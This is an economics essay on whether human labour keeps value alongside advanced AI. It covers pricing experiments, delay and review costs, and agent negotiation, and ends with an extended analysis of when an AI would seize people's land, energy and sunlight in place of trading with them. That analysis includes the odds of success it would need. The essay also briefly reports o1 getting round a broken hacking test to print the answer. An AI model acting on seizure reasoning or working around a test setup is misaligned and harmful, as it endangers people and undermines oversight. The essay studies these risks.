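People readily say that they value human work. In *Struggle Premium*, a survey from 2026, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for work by AI. Earlier experiments found a similar preference in how people judge pictures, and *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) reports that viewers thought art more valuable when its label described it as human-made. But in neither case did the answer cost anybody money. (*Struggle Premium* (2026) treats the stated willingness as support for the idea that people value visible effort.)

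When buyers spend their own money, the preference for human work is much harder to find. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the start of a short story, labelled as written by a human or by AI, and asked how much money and how much of their own work they would give to read the rest. Readers judged the story less favourably when it was labelled as AI, but they offered as much of both and spent as long reading it.

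The largest of these tests, with 1,025 participants in all, is a small market for computer games. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had ordinary people and creative professionals redesign simple games by giving instructions to an AI that wrote the code. Another AI also gave instructions to the same coding AI. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play each new game for a minute instead of the basic version, and some had to pay.

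In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. The AI also beat the professionals, by a smaller margin, even though the human designers could test and revise their games and the AI could not. The designers had expected to win. The most important result here is that telling buyers who had designed the games did not measurably change the AI's advantage. Across the studies, its games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human ones when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference well within the range of chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

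This seriously weakens the hope that a "made by humans" label will save creative jobs, but the experiment tested the idea under unfavorable conditions. An AI wrote the code for every game, so the human contribution was a few messages to the AI. The buyer never met the designer and played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers might behave differently if they knew the person who made the product.

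An experiment with art prints gave a more encouraging result. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid real money for prints, some made by a person and some with AI. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. He thinks people see anything from an AI as reproducible, however many copies exist. That is a good reason for a collector to prefer a human artist, but it is little help in predicting whether a patient would pay extra for a human nurse, because a nurse's appeal presumably doesn't depend on her being one of a kind.

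Imas says that no one has yet run the experiment that would settle the matter. In a conversation with Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, he described a doctor who only talks with patients because a machine does the paperwork and diagnosis. The doctor's job survives if patients will pay more to hear the news from a person than from the machine. Researchers would need to measure that preference for each task, and Imas said that they do not have the data. He accepts that his argument fails if the preference turns out to be weak or to hold for only a few jobs.

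### How many people such demand would employ

Most people could end up without work despite a strong preference for human work. Restrepo argues that even if everybody treated some art or sport as priceless, it would bring growing wages only to "a select few". This kind of success also depends on where one lives, and he remarks that the American football star Tom Brady would be poor if he were Colombian. One singer's recording can satisfy a billion listeners, so strong demand for human singing doesn't require many singers.

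The jobs are in services that nobody can record or share. If everyone received two hours a day of one-to-one service, such as nursing, tutoring or barbering, that would take 14 hours of work a week per person, or 28 hours per worker if half the population worked. If people received the same two hours in groups of thirty, each worker would be needed for less than an hour a week. Imas is right that most of these workers need not be Picasso, but his forecast of plentiful jobs requires people to want individual attention more than performances.

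The workers also need customers with money. A barber and a tutor without savings can trade haircuts for lessons, but neither can grow food for the other. Workers like them must together sell enough to the owners of machines to pay for whatever they buy from those owners. Patel adds that only people want human service. Machines that build factories for other machines don't need baristas, so if most economic activity becomes work of that kind, the part that employs people will be a small share of the economy.

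People could earn enough to live on from a small share of the economy. If the owners of machines took in $200 trillion a year and spent 5 per cent of it on services performed by people, they could pay 200 million workers $50,000 each. Spread over two billion workers, that would be $5,000 each. Since the qualification for this work is being human, everyone who lost a job elsewhere could try to enter it. The lower figure may therefore be closer to the truth, unless spending grows as fast as the number of applicants.

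Spending might even shrink as a share of income, because wealth tends to accumulate with people who don't spend it. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell compared someone who eventually has enough machines and turns to human company with someone who always wants more machines, perhaps to explore the universe. The second person saves more and in the long run owns nearly everything. Imas replied that tycoons have usually ended up buying things and building libraries, and that they eventually die. He conceded that much of his argument would change if people could live forever.

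Imas's forecast is also mainly about rich countries, where rising incomes could pay for the tutors and nurses. He is more worried about countries that have developed by exporting standard goods. A buyer in Chicago may care who tailors a suit but doesn't care who sews a T-shirt, and a machine near Chicago could soon sew the T-shirt for less.

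## The case that slow partners are too costly to deal with

A wage ceiling of $20 for a care visit leaves out the cost of arranging and checking the visit. Somebody has to find a carer, explain what the old man needs and make sure afterwards that he has eaten. In Eaton and Kortum's model, where some cargo spoils on the way, costs of this kind can end trade between two countries without changing either one's comparative advantage.

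In a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter argued that trade between people and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might fail because people are slow. The AI could use more resources making a request to a human and waiting for the answer, perhaps with some of its processes idle, than doing the job itself. The commenter added that the AI might get more from people's atoms than from their work, but that argument doesn't depend on people's speed. If the first argument is right, people could have a comparative advantage in something and still have no customers.

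### Bradbury's argument about delay

The argument goes back at least to August 1999, when members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum about the far future of technology, discussed whether superintelligences would have any use for humanity. One member brought up comparative advantage. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *SI Comparative Advantage*, accepted the principle but argued that delay could cancel it.

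Bradbury estimated that a day's delay costs about $10 in the ordinary economy, roughly the price difference between overnight and two-day delivery. For a superintelligence, the same kind of delay would mean losing years of computing at 10^42 instructions a second. He asked whether Spain would have paid for Columbus's voyages if fetching the spices had taken as long as 142 trips around the world. A distant supplier could have a large comparative advantage in producing some piece of information and still find no buyer.

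Bradbury was thinking of trade between superintelligences around different stars, not of slow human thought. A question and its answer would take years to travel between them at the speed of light, so he expected them to ask only about problems that would take them many years to solve on their own. Other buyers could also work out the answer while it was on its way, so the market might have shrunk by the time it arrived. Bradbury wrote that delay and shrinking markets together turn comparative advantage "into a no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

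The argument applies to people if slow thinking, rather than distance, causes the delay. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human can do a week's worth of human thinking while it waits ten minutes for a reply. At a million times human speed, it can do 19 years' worth, which is as long as it would take to send a message to a star nine and a half light years away and get a reply.

But a message Bradbury had sent nine days earlier suggests a way around the problem. He imagined that superintelligences would have little to do most of the time and would sleep until an alarm signaled that something interesting had happened. A mind that can sleep through a delay, or think about something else, does not lose the years of computing that worried him.

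### What the waiting costs

A fast mind that deals with a slow person has to state its request, wait for the answer and check it. Anything that depends on the answer also starts late. With these costs included, the most an employer will pay becomes

r × (machine time saved − machine time spent on the trade) − cost of the delay.

At a rent of $40 an hour, a care visit saves thirty minutes of machine time, worth $20. If stating the request and checking the result take a minute of machine time, the most a buyer would pay for the visit falls to $19.33. An hour of a person's analysis saves only 3.6 seconds, worth 4 cents, so a minute of overhead outweighs the saving. Overhead therefore does least harm to the work in which people have a comparative advantage. With the uniform machine, however, an hour of any human work saves only 3.6 seconds, so a minute of overhead ends all trade.

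Making machines more expensive to hire doesn't solve this, because a higher rent raises the cost of the minute spent arranging the work by the same proportion as the value of the 3.6 seconds saved. On Am I Stronger Yet?, Newman also counts finding the right person and agreeing on a price among the costs of hiring people. The reader who thought AI would be too busy with research to compete gave the same answer to this point. That answer is better when a human customer arranges the work, since the customer's time doesn't become more expensive when the machine's does.

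Waiting is probably the least important cost of dealing with slow partners, though it sounds like the worst. If a machine sat idle during an hour-long care visit, the wait would cost $40, twice what the visit saves. A ten-minute wait for a reply would cost $6.67, however much thinking the machine could have done in that time. If the owner gives the machine other work in the meantime, the only cost of waiting is that of putting one job aside and picking it up again.

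Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, measured this cost for AI agents that stop to ask permission, for example before changing an airline booking. They ran a language model on four chips. When an agent pauses, the operator can keep its working memory on the chips, move it to the computer's ordinary memory, or delete it and rebuild it later. Their measurements imply the following costs for a ten-minute wait, where a chip-second is one second's use of one chip:

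| During the wait, the operator | Chip-seconds |
|---|---|
| leaves all four chips idle | 2,400 |
| keeps the agent's memory on the chips while they serve others | about 11 |
| deletes the memory and rebuilds it afterwards | 1.9 |
| moves the memory elsewhere and brings it back | 0.02 |

Parking an agent takes this little chip time only while ordinary memory has room for it. With twice as many agents waiting as that memory could hold, the average rose to between 0.7 and 0.9 chip-seconds when the operator managed the memory well. Keeping too many paused agents on the chips is worse. When 72 were kept there, the system completed 41 per cent fewer requests from everybody else. The agents in these tests had also read only a few thousand words each, and one in the middle of a long project would have far more to reload. Even so, rebuilding an agent's memory could take several hundred times as much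 chip time and still use less than leaving the chips idle would waste.

A machine's owner should lose little machine time of value while waiting for a person's reply. The machine can do other valuable work if its time is scarce, and leaving it idle matters little if its time is plentiful. But the owner cannot avoid delays to work that needs the reply. Sometimes the reply also arrives too late to be useful, as in financial markets, where a price may have moved before a person has read it.

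A care visit can start late without much consequence because none of the machine's other work depends on the old man's lunch. But a delay matters a great deal when a person's work comes in the middle of a chain of steps that each need the previous step's result.

### The 100-hour project

Suppose a project takes 100 hours at human speed, and five of those hours go to steps that only a person can do. A machine does the rest.

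| | Machine's steps | Human steps | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at human speed | 95 hours | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| Machine 1,000 times as fast | 5.7 minutes | 5 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Machine 1,000,000 times as fast | 0.3 seconds | 5 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Machine 1,000 times as fast, doing every step | 6 minutes | none | 6 minutes |

In the second row, the human steps take up 98 per cent of the time. Making the machine another thousand times faster saves less than six minutes, while a person who works twice as fast saves two and a half hours.

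*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same arithmetic, Amdahl's law, to chip design, but notes that the steps in real projects don't all happen one after another, and that a project's length also depends on when people are available. If the five human hours consist of ten half-hour reviews, and each waits half an hour to be started, the project takes ten hours. If the reviewer does one a day, it takes well over a week. An employer in a hurry might pay more for someone who responds immediately than for someone who thinks quickly.

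People who do the steps left after automation can earn a lot. Suppose a woman used to do a whole project alone for $5,000, or $50 an hour. With a machine doing the rest, she spends five hours on it and pays about $4 for machine time. If clients still paid $5,000, she would earn nearly $1,000 an hour. Clients won't keep paying that much if other workers can do the same, because each worker can now finish about twenty projects in the time one used to take. But even if the price falls to $500, she earns $99 an hour. She earns less per hour than before only if the price falls below about $254. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) similarly finds that partial automation can raise workers' incomes because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

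By the same numbers, her client has a reason to replace her. She charges $500 a project, so a machine that could also do her steps would save the client nearly $500 and five hours each time. The more work her steps delay, the more it is worth spending to automate them.

A client might stop using a human reviewer before the machine is as good as she is. In Choi and Joshi's test cases, a simulated customer approved between 93 and 96 per cent of the actions the agent proposed. Suppose a human reviewer rightly refuses one action in twenty, and a bad action costs $100 to fix. Asking her is worth $5 per action on average. If the delay costs more than $5 per action, the client saves money by dropping the review and paying to fix the mistakes.

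The reviewer's value also falls as the machine becomes more reliable. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang 2026), a person has to check often enough that the work between checks has at least an 80 per cent chance of being free of errors. A machine that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time needs a check every 22 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it needs one every 223 steps, so nine tenths of the checks are no longer needed.

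*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes jobs as sequences of steps in which AI can pass its output straight from one step to the next, so that a person has to check only the last. It shows that an employer may then give AI even a step in which people have the comparative advantage.

Suppose a report takes three steps, the second of which is finding the data. AI gets the first and third right nine times in ten, and the second eight times in ten. A person spends ten minutes instructing the AI and checking its work on each attempt, whether it covers one step or all three. Finding the data by hand takes eight minutes, while getting it from the AI takes 12.5 minutes on average because some attempts fail. Considered alone, this step should go to the person. But then the person has to instruct the AI and check its work separately for the first and third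 steps, which brings the total to about 30 minutes. If the AI does all three steps in a row, the person spends about 15 minutes, including failed attempts.

Demirer and colleagues find some evidence of this in records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. AI was more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring steps. The evidence is indirect, because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

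The argument also suggests that people's work is safer when it has few long stretches that could be handed to an AI. A lecturer prepares much of the research, slides and examples in one block before the lecture, and can hand over the whole block. A tutor prepares and explains while responding to a student, so there are fewer long stretches to hand over. That protection could end suddenly if an AI became good enough to run a whole tutoring session, because it would not need to hand any work back to the tutor.

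### Which human steps would remain

Liang gives the most general reason to think that people will still do some of the steps. He divides the effort of directing an AI into saying what one wants, breaking the task into pieces, checking the results and correcting mistakes. As long as some fixed fraction of the decisions needs a person, a project ten times as large needs ten times as many human hours. Better AI reduces the fraction, but the hours still grow in proportion to the project. In one of his simulations, an AI that can guess nothing about its user's wishes requires 1.05 units of human effort per decision. If it guesses 99 per cent of them correctly, it requires only 0.06 units, nearly all for checking.

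This result depends heavily on its assumptions, as Liang says. Automatic tests could replace much of the checking, and an AI that learned during a task would have fewer and fewer questions to ask. An AI pursuing its own goals would not need people to tell it what they want. The human steps are hardest to remove when the project is for a person, because an AI cannot finish a house to somebody's taste without learning that taste.

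But telling a machine what one wants is part of being a customer, and nobody gets paid for it. A person can earn a living from a human step that cannot be removed only if somebody else insists on it. For example, a law might require a human engineer to sign off on a bridge, or a patient might refuse to discuss an operation with a machine. The engineer could then charge a high fee, as long as there were few other engineers and the law did not change.

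### Ants and toddlers

People most often dismiss trade with a superior mind by pointing out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants have plenty to offer, since they could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks or leave the kitchen when asked.

She estimates what it would cost to hire ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she guesses that $5 would be enough to tempt them away from foraging. She supposes that a colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass in three weeks, moving about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

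Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. People can't tell ants what needs cleaning or offer them sugar for doing it, and ants may not have the memory to keep a bargain. AI can talk to people, so that obstacle would not exist between them. They also wouldn't need to share many ideas, since "Leave the kitchen and we'll put honey in the garden" would be enough for a useful deal.

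The ant example also shows that slowness need not prevent trade, since the ants could clean the floor overnight, when nobody is waiting to use it. But Grace's $5 covers only their pay. Even if the ants can understand a request, somebody still has to spend time instructing them and inspecting the floor. If a human cleaner would take half an hour and cost $17.50, the ants are cheaper only if this takes less than about 21 minutes of somebody's time at the same rate.

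Grace herself points out a more serious difference. Ants can get into places people can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything people do. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. She thinks people might still have plenty of niche work for a while, since AI could become very powerful before it could do everything.

People don't hire toddlers as cooks, even though toddlers can talk. A commenter on LessWrong imagines having $77 worth of ingredients for dinner when a toddler offers to cook it, and asks at what price one should accept. If the toddler would ruin the meal half the time, the expected loss is $38.50 in ingredients, plus the time an adult spends keeping the toddler safe near the stove. Even free help would leave the adult worse off unless cooking the dinner themselves would cost more than the expected loss and the supervision time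 combined.

The toddler example is a good reply to anyone who thinks every worker is worth hiring at some positive wage. But the toddler's problem is bad cooking, not slow cooking. A grandfather who takes all afternoon to make an excellent dinner is good help if he starts at lunchtime. Adults would be in the toddler's position only in work such as surgery, where their mistakes are serious and the machine makes very few. Wiping a table or keeping an old man company carries much less risk.

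Checking can also take up the worker's time. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 advertisements for paid tasks, nearly all on RentAHuman, a website publicised as a place where AI agents could hire people. About 37 per cent asked for photographs as proof, 27 per cent for video and 31 per cent for proof of identity. Some employers wanted repeated checks. A machine can check a photograph in moments, but the worker has to take it and may have to travel to do so. If proving that an hour's work is finished takes another fifteen minutes, a $20 fee for that hour works out at $16 an hour.

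The advertisements are weak evidence about how machines treat the people they hire. Only 72 were labelled as having an AI agent or bot as the employer. Of these, 75 per cent involved physical work, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of those with a human label. But the 72 came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data. He also studied only what employers asked for, not whether anybody did the work or got paid.

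### Sending a machine to negotiate

People could avoid some of these costs by having AI agents deal with fast machines for them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the costs of using markets explain much of how firms are organised. These costs come from finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and enforcing them, all of which AI agents may soon do very cheaply.

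A carer could tell an AI agent which hours she is free, how far she will travel and the lowest pay she will accept. The agent could then answer a thousand enquiries from other machines while she slept. It could also turn the machines' requests into clear instructions and keep a record of her work for future customers. This would remove most of the time and effort of finding her and agreeing on a price, though the visit itself would take as long as before.

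However, the agent has to know what she wants. Shahidi and colleagues point out that acting for a house seller, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, is easier than acting for a buyer, who may care about dozens of things. A person choosing work is more like the buyer. She may not be able to list everything that matters to her, and the agent may misunderstand what she does say. A good agent must also recognise when to ask her, and each time it asks, the other side must again wait for a human reply.

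Agents bring risks of their own. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) warns that a buyer's agent may ignore its budget, and that some agents negotiate better than others. A carer with a cheap agent might therefore get a worse deal from a company with a better one. There is also a risk when one side has to spend time or money before the other commits. A carer who has already crossed town for a visit is in a poor position to refuse if the customer then offers half the fee. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies contracts that AI agents negotiate and write themselves, which could help by fixing the terms before she leaves home.

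A very good AI agent could threaten people who sell their judgement. If it can predict an expert's answers well enough to reply for her, clients have little reason to pay for her own. It could spare her the routine questions and leave her the difficult ones, but only until it could answer those too. A carer whose agent only makes her appointments has less to fear.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers a proposal to give every worker an AI agent that bargains with employers over automation. It concludes that the proposal would fail even if negotiating cost nothing, because each firm gains by automating regardless of what its rivals do, and a firm that holds back loses customers to firms that automate.

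## The case that people's resources are worth more than their trade

Ricardo compared trading with a neighbour to leaving the neighbour alone. A third possibility is that Portugal sends soldiers to take the English fields.

Conversion means taking the inputs that a trading partner lives on and using them directly. It could be the most profitable choice for a much faster mind, because people live on land, energy and matter, and a machine may be able to do more with all of these than they can. If conversion is more profitable than trade, an AI could prefer taking the field that feeds a carer to trading with her, even if Ricardo's proof of comparative advantage applies to her.

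### The argument over spare atoms

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, prompted Bradbury's argument about delay by bringing up comparative advantage on the Extropians list in August 1999. He was answering Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Assange had written that superintelligences with a drive to control the material they run on would multiply, and that the others would become food. He thought it "nothing short of religious faith" to expect them to do anything with humanity except grind it up for atoms. Sandberg replied that comparative advantage gives even a superintelligence a reason to keep lesser creatures in its economy.

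Others on the list had already discussed the atoms in July, when Bradbury quoted Eugene Leitl's reply to someone who thought it wasteful to destroy unique people for raw material. Leitl argued that the atoms of a human body could produce far more variety, and faster, if rearranged. Bradbury agreed with him about the atoms but disagreed about what a rational being would want.

Chris Hibbert then corrected Bradbury's summary of the theorem, which had left out the case of a producer who is worse at everything. But he began to doubt that the theorem settled the matter, because it takes the producers as given. Over a long period, the worst producers might disappear from the population, especially if they had inherited their handicap, "like being biological".

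Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, raised two objections within the hour. He pointed out that chimpanzees don't generally find work as janitors. He added that the theorem fails if the worst producers are inefficiently using resources that the best producers could use instead. Bradbury answered his message the same day.

The remark about chimpanzees is easy to answer because, as Bradbury replied, comparative advantage requires that both parties can do the job. His answer to the other objection was that distance can make resources not worth taking. A superintelligence would leave even a very bad manufacturer alone if recovering a tenth of its raw materials took a thousand years and used a century of a star's output. Distance may protect a civilisation around another star, but people and their machines are on the same planet.

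Vladimir Nesov stated the problem more clearly in the 2010 LessWrong discussion. Comparative advantage shows that using an inefficient partner is better than ignoring it. Nesov argued that when the partner can be converted into something else, trade must also be better than conversion, and that it won't be if conversion takes few resources and produces something much more efficient. He thought economists could reasonably ignore this option because present-day societies mostly don't have it.

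### Two hamburgers for a video

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* quantifies the difference with an example in which a person and an AI can each make hamburgers and cat videos, and energy is the only input.

| | Joules per hamburger | Joules per video | Hamburgers given up per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| AI | 5 | 20 | 4 |

Any price between one and four hamburgers per video benefits both the person and the AI. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, they spend 10,000 joules making the video and get food that would have taken them 20,000 joules to make. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20, so it saves 10 joules. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos.

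The person can't fix this by lowering the price. Even a free video saves the AI only 20 joules, a five-hundredth of the energy used to make it. The wage ceiling follows from the same reasoning. The most that people's work can be worth to the AI, relative to the inputs they use up, depends on the task where the AI's advantage over people is smallest.

The advantage that matters here is output per joule or per acre, which can differ greatly from output per hour. If a machine thinks a thousand times faster than a person but draws a thousand times as much power, it does no more thinking per joule than the person. Hanson's emulations come close to this, since running one faster costs proportionally more. Speed alone is therefore a poor guide to how tempting conversion would be.

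Trade is the better choice for the stronger party only if

gains from trade > value of the seized inputs − cost of seizing them.

The AI has to count all three over the whole future it cares about. Its losses from seizing resources include those from fighting, damage to the things it wants, and whatever others do to it afterwards. In the example, the AI would prefer to trade only if seizing the energy behind each video made it lose more than 9,990 joules.

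The value in this formula is what the inputs are worth to the taker, so the taker can gain without being more efficient than the owner. An AI as wasteful as the person would still gain a video from every 10,000 joules it took. Yudkowsky's condition about inefficient use makes seizure more profitable, but a strong enough AI can profit without it.

Seizure can also fail. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* supposes that the person can make a hundred videos a day and that the world will last only one day. It concludes that the AI would attempt a seizure even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That seems too low. The prize is a million joules, so such a chance is worth 20 joules on average, while the day's trade is worth 1,000. The odds the AI needs depend heavily on what it would lose by failing:

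| If the attempt fails, the AI loses | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| nothing, and trade continues | any chance at all |
| the day's trade | more than 1 in 1,000 |
| the trade and its own energy, if it has as much as the person | just over 1 in 2 |
| the trade and its own energy, if it has 100 times as much as the person | about 99 in 100 |

An AI that is already rich and could lose everything needs to be almost certain of winning before it tries to seize people's resources. This is reassuring only if someone can punish a failed attempt and the AI is not so superior that it can be almost certain of winning.

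The essay adds that a longer future would make the AI accept worse odds. That is true if the attempt has a one-off cost, because the winnings have more time to repay it. But the trade would also last longer, and in the second row of the table the threshold stays at one in a thousand however long the world lasts.

### What a hole for the Earth would cost

In 2024 Yudkowsky applied the argument to sunlight, in reply to advocates of rapid AI development who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Suppose an AI builds a shell around the Sun to collect all its light. Earth blocks about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light, so the AI would give up that fraction of the light if it left a hole for Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger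 $77, but that does not mean he will.

People could try to buy the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a single Oreo for $77. Arnault would have to value the Oreo at more than $77 and have no cheaper way to get one. To keep their sunlight by trading, people would have to produce more value with it, by the superintelligence's standards, than the superintelligence could. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

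This is a sound reply to the argument from the size of the solar system, but it doesn't show that an AI would build the shell. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a shell are partly commercial. He argues that if an OpenAI model ran off to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would treat it as a failure and build another. He also cites OpenAI's o1 model. When the target in a hacking test failed to start, o1 found a way to start it with a command that made it print the answer.

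Persistence of this kind is useful to customers, so companies have good reason to train for it. But persisting at an assigned task is different from wanting all the available energy. The argument requires only one AI that wants all the energy and is strong enough to get it, which makes the conclusion easier to reach. However, a second AI strong enough to stop the first would change the result.

### Whether people could say no

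Sherrinford, a LessWrong author, replied that Yudkowsky was right about the danger but had confused the limits of Ricardo's law with exceptions to it. Yudkowsky had written that the law doesn't keep horses out of the glue factory. Sherrinford answered that horses never traded with their owners, because they could not leave. The law covers only parties who are free to refuse a trade, so what happens to horses is not a counterexample.

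Sherrinford is right, and the correction helps separate two dangers that the horse example combines, low wages and the loss of property. A wild horse with its own meadow doesn't need to earn its feed, so it can ignore the price of tractors. It is in trouble only when somebody wants the meadow. In the same way, people who own enough to live on are safe from low wages as long as they can keep what they own.

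Sherrinford acknowledges that the correction doesn't make anyone safer. A strong enough conqueror may not have to choose between people's land and their labour, since it can take the land and force the inhabitants to work. A reader doubted that a superintelligence would do this, because human work would cost it more than its own and be worse. Sherrinford agreed that this was likely.

Grace's essay about ants gives a reason why the strong often prefer to trade rather than steal. She argues that force is useless for getting most of what ants could offer, because someone who kills a colony gets only its dirt and a few crumbs. A skill is available only while its owner is alive and willing to use it. Grace thinks people who ask why anyone would negotiate when they could steal imagine trade as a swap of existing objects, when much of it creates something neither side had before.

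Her argument holds as long as people's work is worth more than their resources. *AGI and war* argues that this is why powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones instead of conquering them. The United States could occupy Mexico, but most of Mexico's value lies in its people, who are hard to control and would produce much less under occupation. If AGI makes human work cheap, people will live mainly on income from property, which is easier to take than skill.

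As a rough illustration, suppose a country has an income of $1 trillion a year, 60 per cent of it from wages. An invader who drove out the whole population could collect at most $400 billion a year, and probably much less, because the factories would have no workers. If AI then raised the country's income tenfold and wages fell to 1 per cent of it, the invader could lose every worker and still collect $9.9 trillion a year. The invader in *AGI and war* is a human government with its own AI, so the danger exists even if no AI seeks power for itself.

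But property is harder to steal than the essay suggests. A retreating army can wreck a chip factory, and an army that is still fighting can bomb the attacker's factories. Matthew Barnett, who expects wages to fall below the cost of living, argued in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that expensive capital gives both sides a strong reason to avoid war. The country under attack would also have ten times the income to spend on its defence. The resources most at risk are probably those that nobody can easily destroy or carry away, such as land, minerals and sunlight.

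Grace adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. An AI might pay people to leave a place if that costs less than removing them, so the price would depend on how hard they are to remove. Suppose a valley is worth $1 billion to an AI and $500 million to the people who live there, and the AI could clear it by force for $10 million. An AI willing to use force would pay them at most $10 million to leave.

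### Rivals and the cost of a fight

Sandberg's second reply to Assange has held up better than his appeal to comparative advantage. He expected AIs to improve gradually, rather than a single AI improving so quickly that it could decide everyone's future. A would-be superintelligence would be too busy redesigning its own mind to do everything else, so it would pay others to write its new personality, perhaps with a second-hand "cognitive core". The economy would then include agents at every level of ability, from superintelligences to ordinary people, each with business ties to those around it. Any agent that considered "eating people" would face competitors nearly as strong as itself.

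Rivals of equal strength have reasons to respect one another's property, but those reasons don't automatically extend to anybody weaker. Ten equally powerful AIs might agree never to rob each other and to divide what people own into ten parts. In the 1783 treaty that ended the American Revolution, Britain ceded to the United States a vast territory where Native nations lived, and no Native nation took part in the negotiations. Sandberg would presumably answer that business ties protect people, because an AI one step above them that earns its income by trading with them would lose by their ruin and might defend them. That protection lasts only while people have something to sell that such an AI would buy.

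If the strongest AI robs the weakest party, the second strongest may fear being robbed next. One participant in the 2024 discussion argued that by sparing humanity, an AI could show others that it can be trusted while giving up little. Those others might include AIs it meets from other civilisations. Another participant replied that an AI might see people as closer to rocks than to negotiating partners, so other AIs would learn nothing from its treatment of people about how it treats its equals. The first answered that a mind known to have betrayed its makers would still worry anyone dealing with it. Both participants assume that the other AIs would be strong enough for their opinion to matter.

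Barnett's main objection to Yudkowsky was that an AI might lose more than it gained by seizing people's resources. The United States could easily invade Costa Rica but has no reason to, because even small losses would outweigh the gain. An AI would likewise have to weigh people's resistance, and the reaction of everyone else, against a benefit that Barnett considers small, since raw materials are abundant elsewhere. His critics answered that a superintelligence with advanced enough technology could kill everyone before anybody noticed, losing almost nothing. One added that the benefit is larger than it looks, because the universe is expanding and every delay in gathering energy puts some distant star systems permanently out of reach.

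They may partly be describing different times. While an AI depends on power stations and chip factories that people run, people own a large share of everything it could take, but they can also do it a great deal of harm. An AI with factories throughout the solar system would have little to fear or gain from people. In either period, the gain from taking people's resources could be larger or smaller than the harm the AI risks by doing so. People are probably worst off in between, when the AI no longer needs them but has not yet found much to use beyond the Earth.

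*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* lists reasons why strong nations seldom invade weak ones, and several would not hold back an AI. Hardly any nation is better than another at everything, and none is 500 times better. Much of a nation's value is in its people and infrastructure, which a war damages. Governments don't plan for the next ten million years, and they need their citizens' support. Even if invading Britain were in America's interest, American leaders would have great difficulty getting their citizens to agree. An AI acting alone would face no such resistance, though one that belongs to a company or a state might face something similar from the people who work there.

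Property law would also protect people poorly against trading partners who are much cleverer than they are. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked how anyone could respect the property rights of dogs. Even if a dog legally owned a house, nobody could be sure that it understood the contract when it sold the house for a sausage. A fast enough negotiator might acquire most of what people own through bargains they freely agreed to. The reader suggested giving people a permanent basic income, so that no single mistake could ruin them. Many legal systems let children, who are in a comparable position, cancel contracts they should not have made. A similar rule for people who deal with AI would help if the courts could enforce it against the AI.

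### Treaties and battles in North America

Both sides of this argument cite the history of European settlement in North America. Yudkowsky uses it as a case in which the newcomers could gain more by taking land than by trading with its inhabitants. Another LessWrong author claimed that Europeans didn't trade much with Native Americans. A reader called this wildly mistaken, pointing to the trade in furs and deerskins, large purchases of land, and wampum, the Native shell beads that were at times legal money in Massachusetts. The author answered that all of this was minor compared with the theft.

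Settlers sometimes bargained with tribes for land and sometimes fought them for it, so the more useful evidence is about when they did each. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models that choice. According to a summary of the article by the International Center for Law & Economics, settlers arrived with royal charters to land that many tribes could credibly claim to control. Each side then had to decide whether to press its claim. The American Conservative reports that the choice in the model depends on the relative costs of fighting and bargaining. Violence is more likely when one side has better weapons, while a deal is more likely when a tribe has clear land rights that other tribes recognise, because the buyer knows whom to pay.

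The main evidence is a count of treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Anderson and McChesney link the reversal to the standing army that the United States established during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to seek a peaceful settlement. Afterwards they could leave much of the fighting to soldiers other people paid for.

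In terms of the condition for trade, the army lowered the cost of seizure for the people who wanted the land. An Independent Institute review reports a more general version of this idea from a book by Anderson and Hill, that large groups such as the federal government are relatively good at using force and so are more inclined to redistribute property than to exchange it. Another Independent Institute review attributes a different explanation to Anderson, that a standing army needed someone to fight. If so, the army had its own interest in war, besides serving the settlers.

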